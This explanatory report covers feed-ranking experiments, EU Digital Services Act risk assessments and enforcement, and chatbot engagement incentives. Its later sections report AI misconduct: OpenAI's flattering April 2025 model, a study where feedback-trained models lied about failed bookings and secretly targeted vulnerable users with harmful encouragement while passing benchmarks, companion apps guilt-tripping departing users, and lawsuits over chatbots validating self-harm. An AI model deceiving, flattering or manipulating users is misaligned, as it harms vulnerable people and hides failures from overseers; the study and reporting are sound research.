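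Becker (2025), in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, counts this experiment among the clearest causal evidence that platforms' algorithms shape polarization. It is stronger evidence about the effect of the posts than about X's algorithm, because the researchers tested their own reordering, and the result doesn't show how many hostile posts X's ranking adds. The experiment also lasted only ten days, so we don't know how long the two-point change persists.

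Milli and colleagues report that people in the trial who saw fewer hostile posts did not like or share posts any less, which makes the result useful to a platform that wants to reduce hostility. Zuckerberg's condition for a wider downstream change was no material loss of engagement, and a change like this one might have met it more easily.

### Bluesky, 2024

Researchers studying X cannot see or control the whole algorithm. Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so William Brady and colleagues built three and randomly assigned 2,000 American users to them for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, to imitate X and Meta, and another was chronological. The third, which they called "diversified extremity", demoted people who post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

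Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. For example, if outrage made up 10% of the chronological feed, it would have made up about 14% of the engagement feed before the election and 18% after.

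Users of the engagement feed came to see the people in their network as more hostile to political opponents. They also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts, an error in a direction the researchers had not expected. Yet they did not post, like or share significantly differently from the other groups. After the election, people on the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those on the engagement feed.

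Because the researchers knew exactly how each feed worked, they could attribute the differences to the ranking more confidently than anyone studying Facebook from outside. One limitation is that nobody uses their engagement feed at scale, and Meta's has over a hundred prediction models and many demotions that theirs lacked. Another is that Bluesky's users lean left.

### YouTube: what people seek and what it recommends

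The central dispute about YouTube was over "rabbit holes", or whether recommendations lead ordinary viewers step by step to extreme channels. This is hard to test because someone who watches extreme videos gets more of them recommended, so a record of her recommendations mixes the system's influence with her own taste.

Chen and colleagues (2023) combined survey answers with browsing records from 1,181 Americans in 2020. A small group, already high in racial and gender resentment, accounted for most of the viewing of extremist and "alternative" channels. They often subscribed to those channels or arrived by links from other sites, and non-subscribers rarely saw recommendations for them. But the study began after YouTube's 2019 change to borderline videos, so we can't tell from it whether recommendations had never commonly drawn users into extremist content or YouTube had mostly fixed the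 problem by then.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used software in place of people, a method Efstratiou and colleagues call "counterfactual bots". Two bots first watch the same videos a real user watched, so YouTube has the same history for both. One bot then keeps copying the user's choices, while the other follows YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. Comparing what they watch from then on separates the effect of the user's choices from the effect of the recommender. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bots that copied users, and the gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of partisan videos. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations adjusted within about thirty videos.

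The bot experiment is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations did not push people toward partisan videos more than their own choices did. But bots can't become angry or bored, and years of earlier recommendations may have shaped the real users' choices that served as the baseline, which is the same problem as with the follows on X. The method also measures only partisanship, and a recommender that doesn't favor partisan videos could still concentrate sad or dieting videos on a susceptible teenager.

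### Agreement on exposure, disagreement on attitudes

All of the feed trials found that ranking changes what people see, often by a lot. They mostly found that it increases hostile content. Facebook users who left the ranked feed in 2020 saw 43% less uncivil content, and the Twitter and Bluesky results point the same way. Misinformation was different, because Facebook's ranking in 2020 reduced content from untrustworthy sources, partly as a result of the emergency changes. Ranking seems able to increase or reduce almost any kind of content, depending on how the company designs it.

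The results for attitudes are harder to reconcile. Switching off the algorithm on Facebook, Instagram or X had no detectable effect on attitudes. Switching it on at X changed some opinions but not affective polarization, while moving hostile posts up or down did change affective polarization. This may be partly because the trials changed different things. Facebook's chronological feed removed uncivil posts, which might reduce polarization, but it added untrustworthy ones, which might increase it. It also reduced the time people spent on the platform. If people saw a fifth fewer posts, the 15% rise in the political share would leave them with about 8% fewer political posts in total. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the hostile posts, so their trial had no such offsetting changes.

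The questions differed too. Party loyalty is hard to change in a few weeks, while an opinion about a current investigation or a foreign leader can change with the news. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is one reason X users' opinions shifted but their partisanship didn't. Someone who feels worse about the other party right after reading an angry tweet may also have stopped feeling that way by the time they take a general survey.

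In a 2018 experiment, people who were paid to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before an election became less polarized on a combined index. But the index included how much news they saw that favored their own side, which Messing argues is a possible cause of polarization rather than a part of it. Without that item, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

### Why trials on individuals miss network and long-run effects

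When researchers change one person's feed, her friends, the politicians she follows and the people whose posts she reads keep the feeds they had. The trial therefore doesn't measure what would happen if everyone's feed changed, which is what a regulator deciding about a platform usually wants to know.

The two can differ a great deal. Suppose a ranked feed directly raises each user's hostility by d, and each user also picks up a fraction c of the average hostility of the people around her. If only one user gets the feed, her hostility rises by d. If everyone does, the rise feeds back on itself and settles at:

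total effect = d / (1 − c)

If the direct effect d is 0.02 SDs and c is 0.5, the total effect is 0.04 SDs. If c is 0.9, the total is 0.20 SDs, ten times what a trial on individuals would measure. The 2020 trial could not have reliably detected a direct effect of 0.02 SDs. Nobody has a good estimate of c for political hostility, and it could be negative if people react to hostile neighbors by becoming more conciliatory.

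Milli and colleagues point out that the 2020 trial, like Facebook's A/B tests, could not measure how ranking changes what authors write. Messing adds that the 2020 studies did not change the systems that suggest friends, pages and groups, which determine much of what a feed can contain.

A platform could reduce these problems by assigning whole regions or clusters of friends to one feed, so that most of a user's contacts switch feeds when she does. This design would have far fewer independent units, so its estimates would be much less precise. To measure long-run effects, the platform could randomly give some new users a chronological feed from the day they join and keep them on it for years, so that the algorithm would not already have shaped whom they follow. Outsiders can't run either experiment without the company, and the longest of these feed trials lasted three months.

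Averages also hide people who react strongly. If a feed made 2% of users worse off by half an SD and didn't affect anyone else, the average effect would be 0.01 SDs, well inside the Facebook trial's margin of error. The X trial was too small to examine most subgroups reliably. It found no significant effect on life satisfaction, but its participants were adults with an average age of about 50, so the result gives little reassurance about fifteen-year-old girls.

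## Mandatory risk assessments: the EU Digital Services Act

Many experiments that could show how ranking affects people need a platform's help, and platforms have mostly been free to refuse it. The European Union's Digital Services Act limits that freedom. Since August 2023, the largest services have had to assess and reduce the risks their systems create, pay for a yearly audit and share data with some researchers.

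These duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates and supervises these services. It had designated 28 by the end of August 2026, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

### Duties about posts and duties about systems

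The Act keeps item-level moderation and adds procedural requirements. Hosts must offer an easy way to report illegal items. A host that removes or demotes a post for breaking the law or the host's rules must send the author a statement of reasons. Platforms must also hear appeals, and a user who loses can take the dispute to a certified outside body. These procedures don't help the fifteen-year-old with the dieting posts, because every post in her feed is legal and within the platform's rules.

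Her feed does come under Article 34, which requires very large services to assess systemic risk at least once a year, and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact. The article lists four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
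- negative effects on public health and minors, gender-based violence, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being

The company must weigh the severity and probability of each risk and consider what influences them. The first influence the Act lists is the design of recommender systems, its term for ranking and recommendation software. In February 2026 a reporter asked Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier about a racist video that President Trump had shared. "We're not looking at individual content from a DSA point of view," Regnier replied, according to TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar*.

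Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a company has found, and its examples include testing and adapting recommender systems. Under Article 37, the company hires and pays an independent auditor every year. Article 38 requires at least one feed option that does not rely on profiling, though users get it only if they select it. That feed need not be chronological. A feed of the most popular content in the country would also qualify.

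Under Article 40, vetted researchers can request data that a company does not publish if they need it to study systemic risks or the measures against them. Other researchers who meet certain conditions can get data that is already publicly accessible. In principle, vetted researchers could obtain a record of what users saw and why the system showed it to them, which nobody has had for Myanmar or for most teenagers.

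### TikTok's assessment of repeated videos

TikTok's 2025 risk assessment directly addresses the kind of feed the fifteen-year-old has. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes how the company handled it.

In its compliance document, TikTok first identifies the risk, which it calls "Concentrated Content". It acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what a person sees, and it accepts the dose argument that repeated viewing may harm well-being even when every video follows TikTok's rules.

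TikTok then rates Concentrated Content as part of a wider category, Online Engagement Risks, which also includes extended use and social comparison. It rates the severity of the whole category "Medium-High" and the probability "Likely", so the inherent risk, before any safeguards, is "Medium-High". A reader can't tell how TikTok would have rated repeated videos alone, because a high risk from repetition and a low one from social comparison could produce the same ratings as two moderate risks.

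The main safeguard TikTok describes is a set of "dispersion" models, which avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that become a problem only when repeated. These models address cumulative exposure, which a demotion multiplier for each post does not. But TikTok doesn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates, and writes only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

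Finally, TikTok rates the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after its safeguards, as "Medium". Part of its evidence is the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that dispersion applies to videos that TikTok does not remove. Suppose one version of the feed shows some teenagers 120 sad videos a day and another never shows anyone more than 20. If all the videos are permitted, TikTok removes the same number in both cases, so it could not use the removal figures to judge whether dispersion works. TikTok also reports how many people adopted the tools that users control themselves, but not what effect those tools had.

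Isola also found little information on how often similar videos followed once someone had watched one, whether they became more extreme, or whether such sequences kept people watching. TikTok could measure all three from its own logs.

### Auditors and outside reviewers

An auditor with access to the company could fill some of these gaps. In the 2026 round, however, TikTok's auditor, KPMG, said it could not assess the company's measures to protect minors, among other areas, because regulators were investigating them. Deloitte left out seven risks at the shopping site Shein for the same reason, some of which concerned its recommender systems. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes this as a pattern across many audits. Auditors say they leave these areas out because they cannot see information that regulators have. As a result,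 the public gets no independent opinion on the areas that worried regulators most.

Auditors sometimes contradict the companies that pay them. AliExpress, a Chinese marketplace, rated fraud on its site as "very low", but its auditor, FTI Consulting, found that the company had not shown that its safeguards against illegal and counterfeit goods were effective enough.

Civil-society reviewers had similar complaints about the published assessments. The European non-profit law centre ECNL (2026) found that TikTok rated its residual risk to fundamental rights as "Medium" without giving enough information for anyone to check the rating. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* compared the first two rounds of reports from all the large services and found no substantive progress in how they treated risks to elections and public debate.

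The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* compares what Meta and TikTok told the EU with internal documents from American lawsuits. Both companies had studied how recommendations, notifications and similar features prolong use and create risks for minors. Their EU assessments concentrated on harmful content and offered comparatively little evidence about design. Meta had also correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break. The lawsuit documents are a selected sample, as Haugen's were, but that can't explain why the companies left their own studies out of their assessments.

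### Enforcement on design

The Commission's enforcement produces three kinds of result, which news reports often confuse. A preliminary finding is a charge, and the Commission may still change its mind after the company has had the chance to read the Commission's file and reply. Commitments are promises by the company that the Commission makes legally binding, without having to decide whether the company broke the law. A fine follows a final decision of non-compliance and can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The table shows the main results up to early December 2026.

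| Result | Date | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary finding | February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design |
| Preliminary finding | July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design |
| Preliminary finding | July 2026 | TikTok | Protection of minors |
| Preliminary finding | November 2026 | TikTok | Repeated recommendations |
| Preliminary finding | December 2026 | Meta | Scam advertisements |
| Binding commitments | November 2026 | Meta | Reporting and appeals |
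| Fine | December 2025 | X | Verification badges, advertising archive, researchers' access to data |
| Fine | July 2026 | AliExpress | Illegal and unsafe products |

The Commission has also fined Temu, another marketplace. The Commission's fines had reached a total of €870 million by the end of August, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. It has not yet made a final decision on the design of TikTok's or Meta's feeds.

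The two findings on addictive design, one against Meta and one against TikTok, concern features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. The Commission said that both companies had assessed the risks poorly and that teenagers could easily dismiss the time-management tools. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs* reports that the Commission told Meta to consider turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and basing recommendations less on engagement. Meta disagreed and pointed to Teen Accounts, which let parents block night-time use and cap daily use at 15 minutes (Engadget's *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*). TikTok called the finding against it "categorically false".

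To support the TikTok finding, Regnier said that TikTok is the most-used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds in the EU, and that 7% of those aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on it. These figures show heavy use, but not how much of it is due to infinite scroll rather than the appeal of the videos.

The November finding is closer to the fifteen-year-old's case. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* raises concerns about "endless and repeated exposure" to content on topics such as sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission found that TikTok's efforts to diversify the feed and its "not interested" button did too little, because the system still gave viewing time priority over what users said they wanted. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* reports that the Commission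 suggested TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal and test its algorithm regularly. TikTok replied that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements about how the platform works.

Dropping viewing time from the recommendation system would remove the signal the girl gave by lingering on the wedding-dress post. But if she also "liked" dieting posts, the system would keep recommending more of them. TikTok could learn how much the change helps by making it for a random group of users and comparing their longest runs of similar videos with those of other users.

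Even if the Commission confirms its findings and fines TikTok for a poor assessment, the decision would add little to the disputed evidence on whether ranking causes harm. To establish a breach of Article 34, the Commission has to show that TikTok did not properly assess a foreseeable risk, but it does not have to prove that the feed made any particular teenager ill. That is a sensible standard for prevention, since a regulator that waited for proof of injury would act too late.

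Meta's November commitments fall under the Act's item-level rules. Reporting illegal content used to take 11 to 20 clicks and must soon take no more than two, and people who appeal will get a text box to explain why (The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*). The Commission opened the case in April 2024 and settled it 31 months later, perhaps partly because compliance can be checked by counting clicks.

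### Objections and replies

One objection is that companies assess themselves. TikTok chose its categories, its scale and its evidence, and the reviewers' complaints mostly follow from that. The usual reply is that nobody else knows the systems as well, and that a written assessment commits the company to a position others can test. The Commission used Meta's assessments this way in its finding on scam advertisements. Meta had identified the risk, which stayed largely unchanged through the first four yearly reports, according to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act by failing to tackle scam ads* (2026). The same facts also support the critics, since four rounds of assessment apparently did little to reduce the scams.

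Critics also say the Act defines the risks too vaguely. "Negative effects on civic discourse" could describe a lie about polling stations or a rude argument about taxes, and Article 34 sets no threshold for either. Defenders can reply that a precise list would soon be out of date and that the Commission can add detail through guidance. Most companies now compare their child-protection measures with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, so guidance seems to work, at least formally.

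A third worry is that the Act's vagueness will restrict speech, because a company that fears a fine may demote lawful posts to be safe. Pressure can also come from American politics. According to Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports*, several American companies changed how they described hate speech and misinformation in their 2025 assessments, reflecting politics at home. In answer to the worry about speech, the Act counts harm to free expression as a risk in its own right, and turning off autoplay treats every opinion alike. This answer is weaker for limits on repeated recommendations, because somebody has to decide that a run of sad videos is a risk and a run of cookie videos isn't, and a teenager who finds comfort in the sad ones may disagree.

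The most serious problem is the lack of an agreed measure. Platforms publish no equivalent of prevalence for runs of similar posts. Companies also keep changing their scales. In 2026 Meta merged its Facebook and Instagram assessments, cutting their length by 45%, and changed how it ranks risks. TikTok and several other companies also reworked their metrics, so TikTok's next rating will be hard to compare with its 2025 rating of "Medium".

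The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, must report every year on the main risks and remedies. Its first report judged the platforms' measures effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*. But *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticizes the report as largely a descriptive compilation, and a summary of companies' own accounts is weak evidence that their measures work.

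A usable measure would not be hard to define. A platform could publish the share of users under 18 who saw more than 50 videos on a listed theme in one day, and the same share for a small random group with dispersion switched off. If the figures were 0.5% and 2%, dispersion would be preventing three-quarters of such days. These figures would measure exposure rather than harm, and people would argue over the themes and the limit of 50. But they could track the figures from year to year.

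Instead of requiring assessments, a government could regulate feeds directly. Australia put forward a proposal on algorithmic feeds in 2026. Inspectors can check compliance with a rule about feeds more easily than they can judge whether an assessment was diligent, but the government has to pick the right remedy for everyone in advance. In the 2020 Facebook trial, the chronological feed showed less uncivil content but more untrustworthy content, so a law requiring it would have reduced one problem and worsened another.

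### ChatGPT

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to come under these duties. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It will then have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those to minors and to users' mental well-being, undergo yearly audits, and answer requests for data. Because OpenAI is bringing advertisements to ChatGPT in Europe, it must also publish an archive of them.

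It is unclear how far the designation extends beyond search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and can also search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision does not appear to separate the two functions. They think the chat function may count as a "related system" under Article 34, but they leave open whether the Commission will ever designate it separately.

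The answer matters for the lonely user who talks to the assistant every evening about his friends. If the duties cover only search, OpenAI must examine how ChatGPT selects and ranks its sources, but his conversations could fall outside the duties because they may never involve a web search. If the duties also cover chat, OpenAI will have to consider how a year of sympathetic answers affects people like him. Google, which the Commission designated earlier for other services, added unhealthy relationships with chatbots to its list of risks in 2026.

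Outside researchers may find ChatGPT harder to study than a social network. Most conversations are private, so the right to publicly accessible data is of little use, and researchers will depend on the slower route for vetted researchers. The first platforms had to assess their risks from August 2023, but the public could not read the results until late 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first assessment would appear in spring 2028.

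## Company disclosures and experiments: what chatbots are optimized for

The public may have to wait until 2028 for OpenAI's first European risk assessment, but the company has already published two accounts that explain one failure in some detail. In April 2025 it released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people and sometimes urged them to act on impulse, and it withdrew that version within days.

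A feed scores posts each time someone opens the app, using that person's predicted reactions. An assistant's developer does the scoring during training, then serves the same model to everybody. Users' reactions can still influence that model if the developer includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in the training ratings, or builds several versions and releases the one that users prefer or return to most.

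Choosing among model versions optimizes less strongly than ranking posts in a feed. If a trait follows a bell curve, the highest of five versions will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a thousand posts about 3.2. A feed also ranks posts separately for each user. But a developer chooses again with every update, so small gains can accumulate. GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, had five major updates in its first year.

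### The April 2025 update

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Each signal has a weight, as each predicted action does in a feed's ranking formula. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

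OpenAI has not published the weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on how much it pleases users, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 7. The primary signal has a weight of 1. If pleasing users has a weight of 0.3, the honest answer scores higher overall, 9.5 to 8.1. One change raises that weight to 0.7, and the honest answer still scores higher, 11.5 to 10.9. A second change of the same size raises it to 1.1, and the flattering answer scores higher, 13.7 to 13.5. Testing either change alone would not have revealed the problem.

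The combined version then went through OpenAI's usual reviews. Scores on fixed sets of test prompts generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI went with the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

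The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI wrote that the withdrawn model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and reinforced negative emotions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

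In its earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The two explanations are compatible, but neither account reports an experiment that tested them. OpenAI could have retrained the model with one ingredient removed at a time and measured how sycophantic each version was. Without such a test, the thumbs-up signal is a plausible main cause but not an established one.

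OpenAI also changed its launch rules. It promised to treat problems of behavior and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. Zuckerberg had set nearly the opposite condition in 2020, when he ruled out a ranking change that would materially reduce Facebook's interaction metric. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests, let some volunteers try models early and announce even subtle updates.

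### Return visits

For *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* report, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said that in the A/B test, users of the April version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back daily, a detail the company's accounts leave out. By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the product team.

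The two versions of events are compatible. OpenAI says its A/B tests measure "usage patterns", among other things, but doesn't say which patterns favored HH. Nobody has published the size of the difference or the length of the test, so outsiders can't tell whether the advantage was large or would have lasted.

Return visits depend on a user's whole experience of the product, including earlier conversations, so OpenAI already had a measure of usage that went beyond single responses. The company had no comparable measure of sycophancy, though Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

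Restoring the old version did not fully solve the problem either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and these included the March version OpenAI had just restored. In August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions, but some users found it cold. In October Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute this, too, to four employees. The product team again had a numerical usage target soon after a less flattering model had disappointed some users, though this does not show that OpenAI made the chatbot more flattering to reach the target.

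### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already tested what happens when users' ratings are the only reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they started with a small, safety-trained Meta model and used another language model to play the users. In each round, they collected the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and trained the model on them, repeating the process until the ratings stopped improving.

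Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking software had failed and the user could not see the failure. In another, the model learned to encourage a self-destructive desire, such as returning to drugs, when the user gave a thumbs-up for encouragement.

Real users would often reward better advice, so the researchers changed the second setting so that only 2% of users rated encouragement highly. The model learned to recognize those users from cues in their background and encouraged only them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This earns the most reward because each group gets the answer it rates highly. It is also the selection problem from the theory of feeds, and it harms the people most susceptible to it.

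A grader who saw one of these bad answers would probably fail it, but it is hard to find the users who get them. If a tester drew 2,000 prompts at random from the training conversations, about 40 would come from the vulnerable group, so the measured failure rate would be at most about 2%. It would be near zero in a test set without such users. When Williams and colleagues ran public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original.

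The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training material, improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. The researchers also used a language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting this stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. In two other settings, the conversations that passed the filter were borderline, and training on them still taught the model to behave harmfully. Zuckerberg had described a similar problem on Facebook, where posts just short of the line for removal got the most engagement.

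It is uncertain how much of this applies to ChatGPT. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful answers, and they acknowledge that one of their settings is unrealistic. The models were small, and commercial developers combine users' clicks with other signals. Paid raters are also harder to exploit individually, since the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument requires only a small minority of real users to reward bad advice, which seems likely. The simulated conversations lasted one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried training over as many as ten, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly, so the experiment offers little evidence about a lonely user who gets sympathy from an assistant every evening for a year.

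Memory could make such targeting easier. In the experiment, the model read a description of each user's background, and a product that remembers past conversations can give the model similar information. OpenAI reported after the April episode that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Farewells on companion apps

Companies that sell companion chatbots for emotional relationships depend directly on people continuing to talk. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined the moment when a user tries to stop. In older conversation data, between 11% and 23% of conversations included a goodbye, with a higher share in longer ones. They then tested six apps. In 200 short chats per app, a language model wrote the user's side, the researchers sent a goodbye, and two people coded the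 app's reply.

| App | Carried advertisements | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 59.0% |
| Talkie | Yes | 57.0% |
| Replika | No | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | No | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | 0% |

The average rate for the first five apps is 37.4%. Manipulative replies included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, pleas not to abandon the chatbot, and hints of something interesting still to come. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, which fits the idea that a company's goals influence its product. The advertising column fits that idea less well. The two apps with the highest rates carried advertisements, but so did Chai, which had a lower rate.

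The table doesn't show whether anyone designed the behavior it records. Some apps host characters that users create, so a clingy reply may come from the character's description or from romantic fiction in the training data. To show that a company optimized for these replies, an investigator would need its training records or A/B tests.

An experiment then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. The researchers had 1,161 adults chat for fifteen minutes with a chatbot built for the study and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned each person a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages after the neutral reply, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages after "before you go, I want to say one more thing". De Freitas and colleagues summarize the result as up to 14 times more engagement, which matches the relative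 increase in messages. The average increase in time was 82 seconds.

Curiosity explained most of the response to the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among those who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. This is fairly direct evidence that engagement can rise while the user is trying to do something else. But the participants were paid, were told when to say goodbye, and had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes.

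In a further experiment, the same farewell tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to quit the app. A company that judged the tactics by minutes of use would therefore tend to keep them, but it might drop them if it tracked whether users were still around months later. Long-term retention is a better measure than time spent in this respect, although return visits were among the measures that favored HH.

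### Stated policy and incentives

Companies' public statements mostly reject engagement as a goal. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that it also paid attention to whether they returned. Its Model Spec has discouraged sycophancy since before the April update. Anthropic took a similar position in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which states that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friend improves their lives.

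The statements are useful because outsiders can hold a company to them, but they don't show how its models behave. OpenAI had a written rule against flattery when it released a flattering model. Return visits don't show how a model behaves either. Explaining why OpenAI tracks them, its spokeswoman Hannah Wong told the *Times* that people returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is often true, but a user may also come back every evening because the assistant always takes his side, and he counts the same as someone who comes back for help with a spreadsheet.

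How a company earns money affects which of these users it wants more of. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each message costs one cent to answer. A subscriber who pays $20 a month leaves the company $17 after 300 messages and $14 after 600, so it loses money on longer conversations, though it still wants him to renew. A free user who sees two cents' worth of advertisements per message leaves it $3 after 300 messages and $6 after 600. Advertising can therefore make extra conversation profitable.

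Advertising also makes the content of conversations more valuable. Tech Justice Law's *April 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2026), by a group that litigates against OpenAI, notes that Meta and OpenAI had announced they would use data from AI products to target advertisements. When OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it did not optimize for time spent. Outsiders could test the first claim by comparing answers with and without advertisements, but checking the second requires information about reward signals and launch decisions that only OpenAI can see.

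### Lawsuits over users' deaths

Families have begun asking courts to review those decisions. The first prominent case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned a companion chatbot. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed, but did not decide whether a chatbot is a "product". According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

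In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had validated his most self-destructive thoughts, and that designing it for engagement had conflicted with safety. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that, to the extent the death had any "cause", his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT had contributed to it (Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*). After the suit, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, a problem that testing single answers would not detect.

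In February 2026 a San Francisco court brought together twelve such cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raines' case. OpenAI also failed to stop a separate suit by the family of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

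A newer lawsuit uses OpenAI's stated policy against the company. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o coached her to stop taking her medication before she died in February 2026. Their lawyers point out that the Model Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a rule users cannot override, while its guidance on medical advice has less authority. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said Wan had used a model it has since discontinued (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*). The company removed GPT-4o from the consumer app the day after her death.

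Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed suits in their own courts on October 14. Geo.tv's *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the eight states accuse the company of misleading users about safety and designing ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that win unwarranted trust. They want court orders changing how OpenAI operates, penalties, and the profits it made from young users who were harmed. This approach has worked against social media, since Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

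OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). In August, it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Two days after the states sued, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

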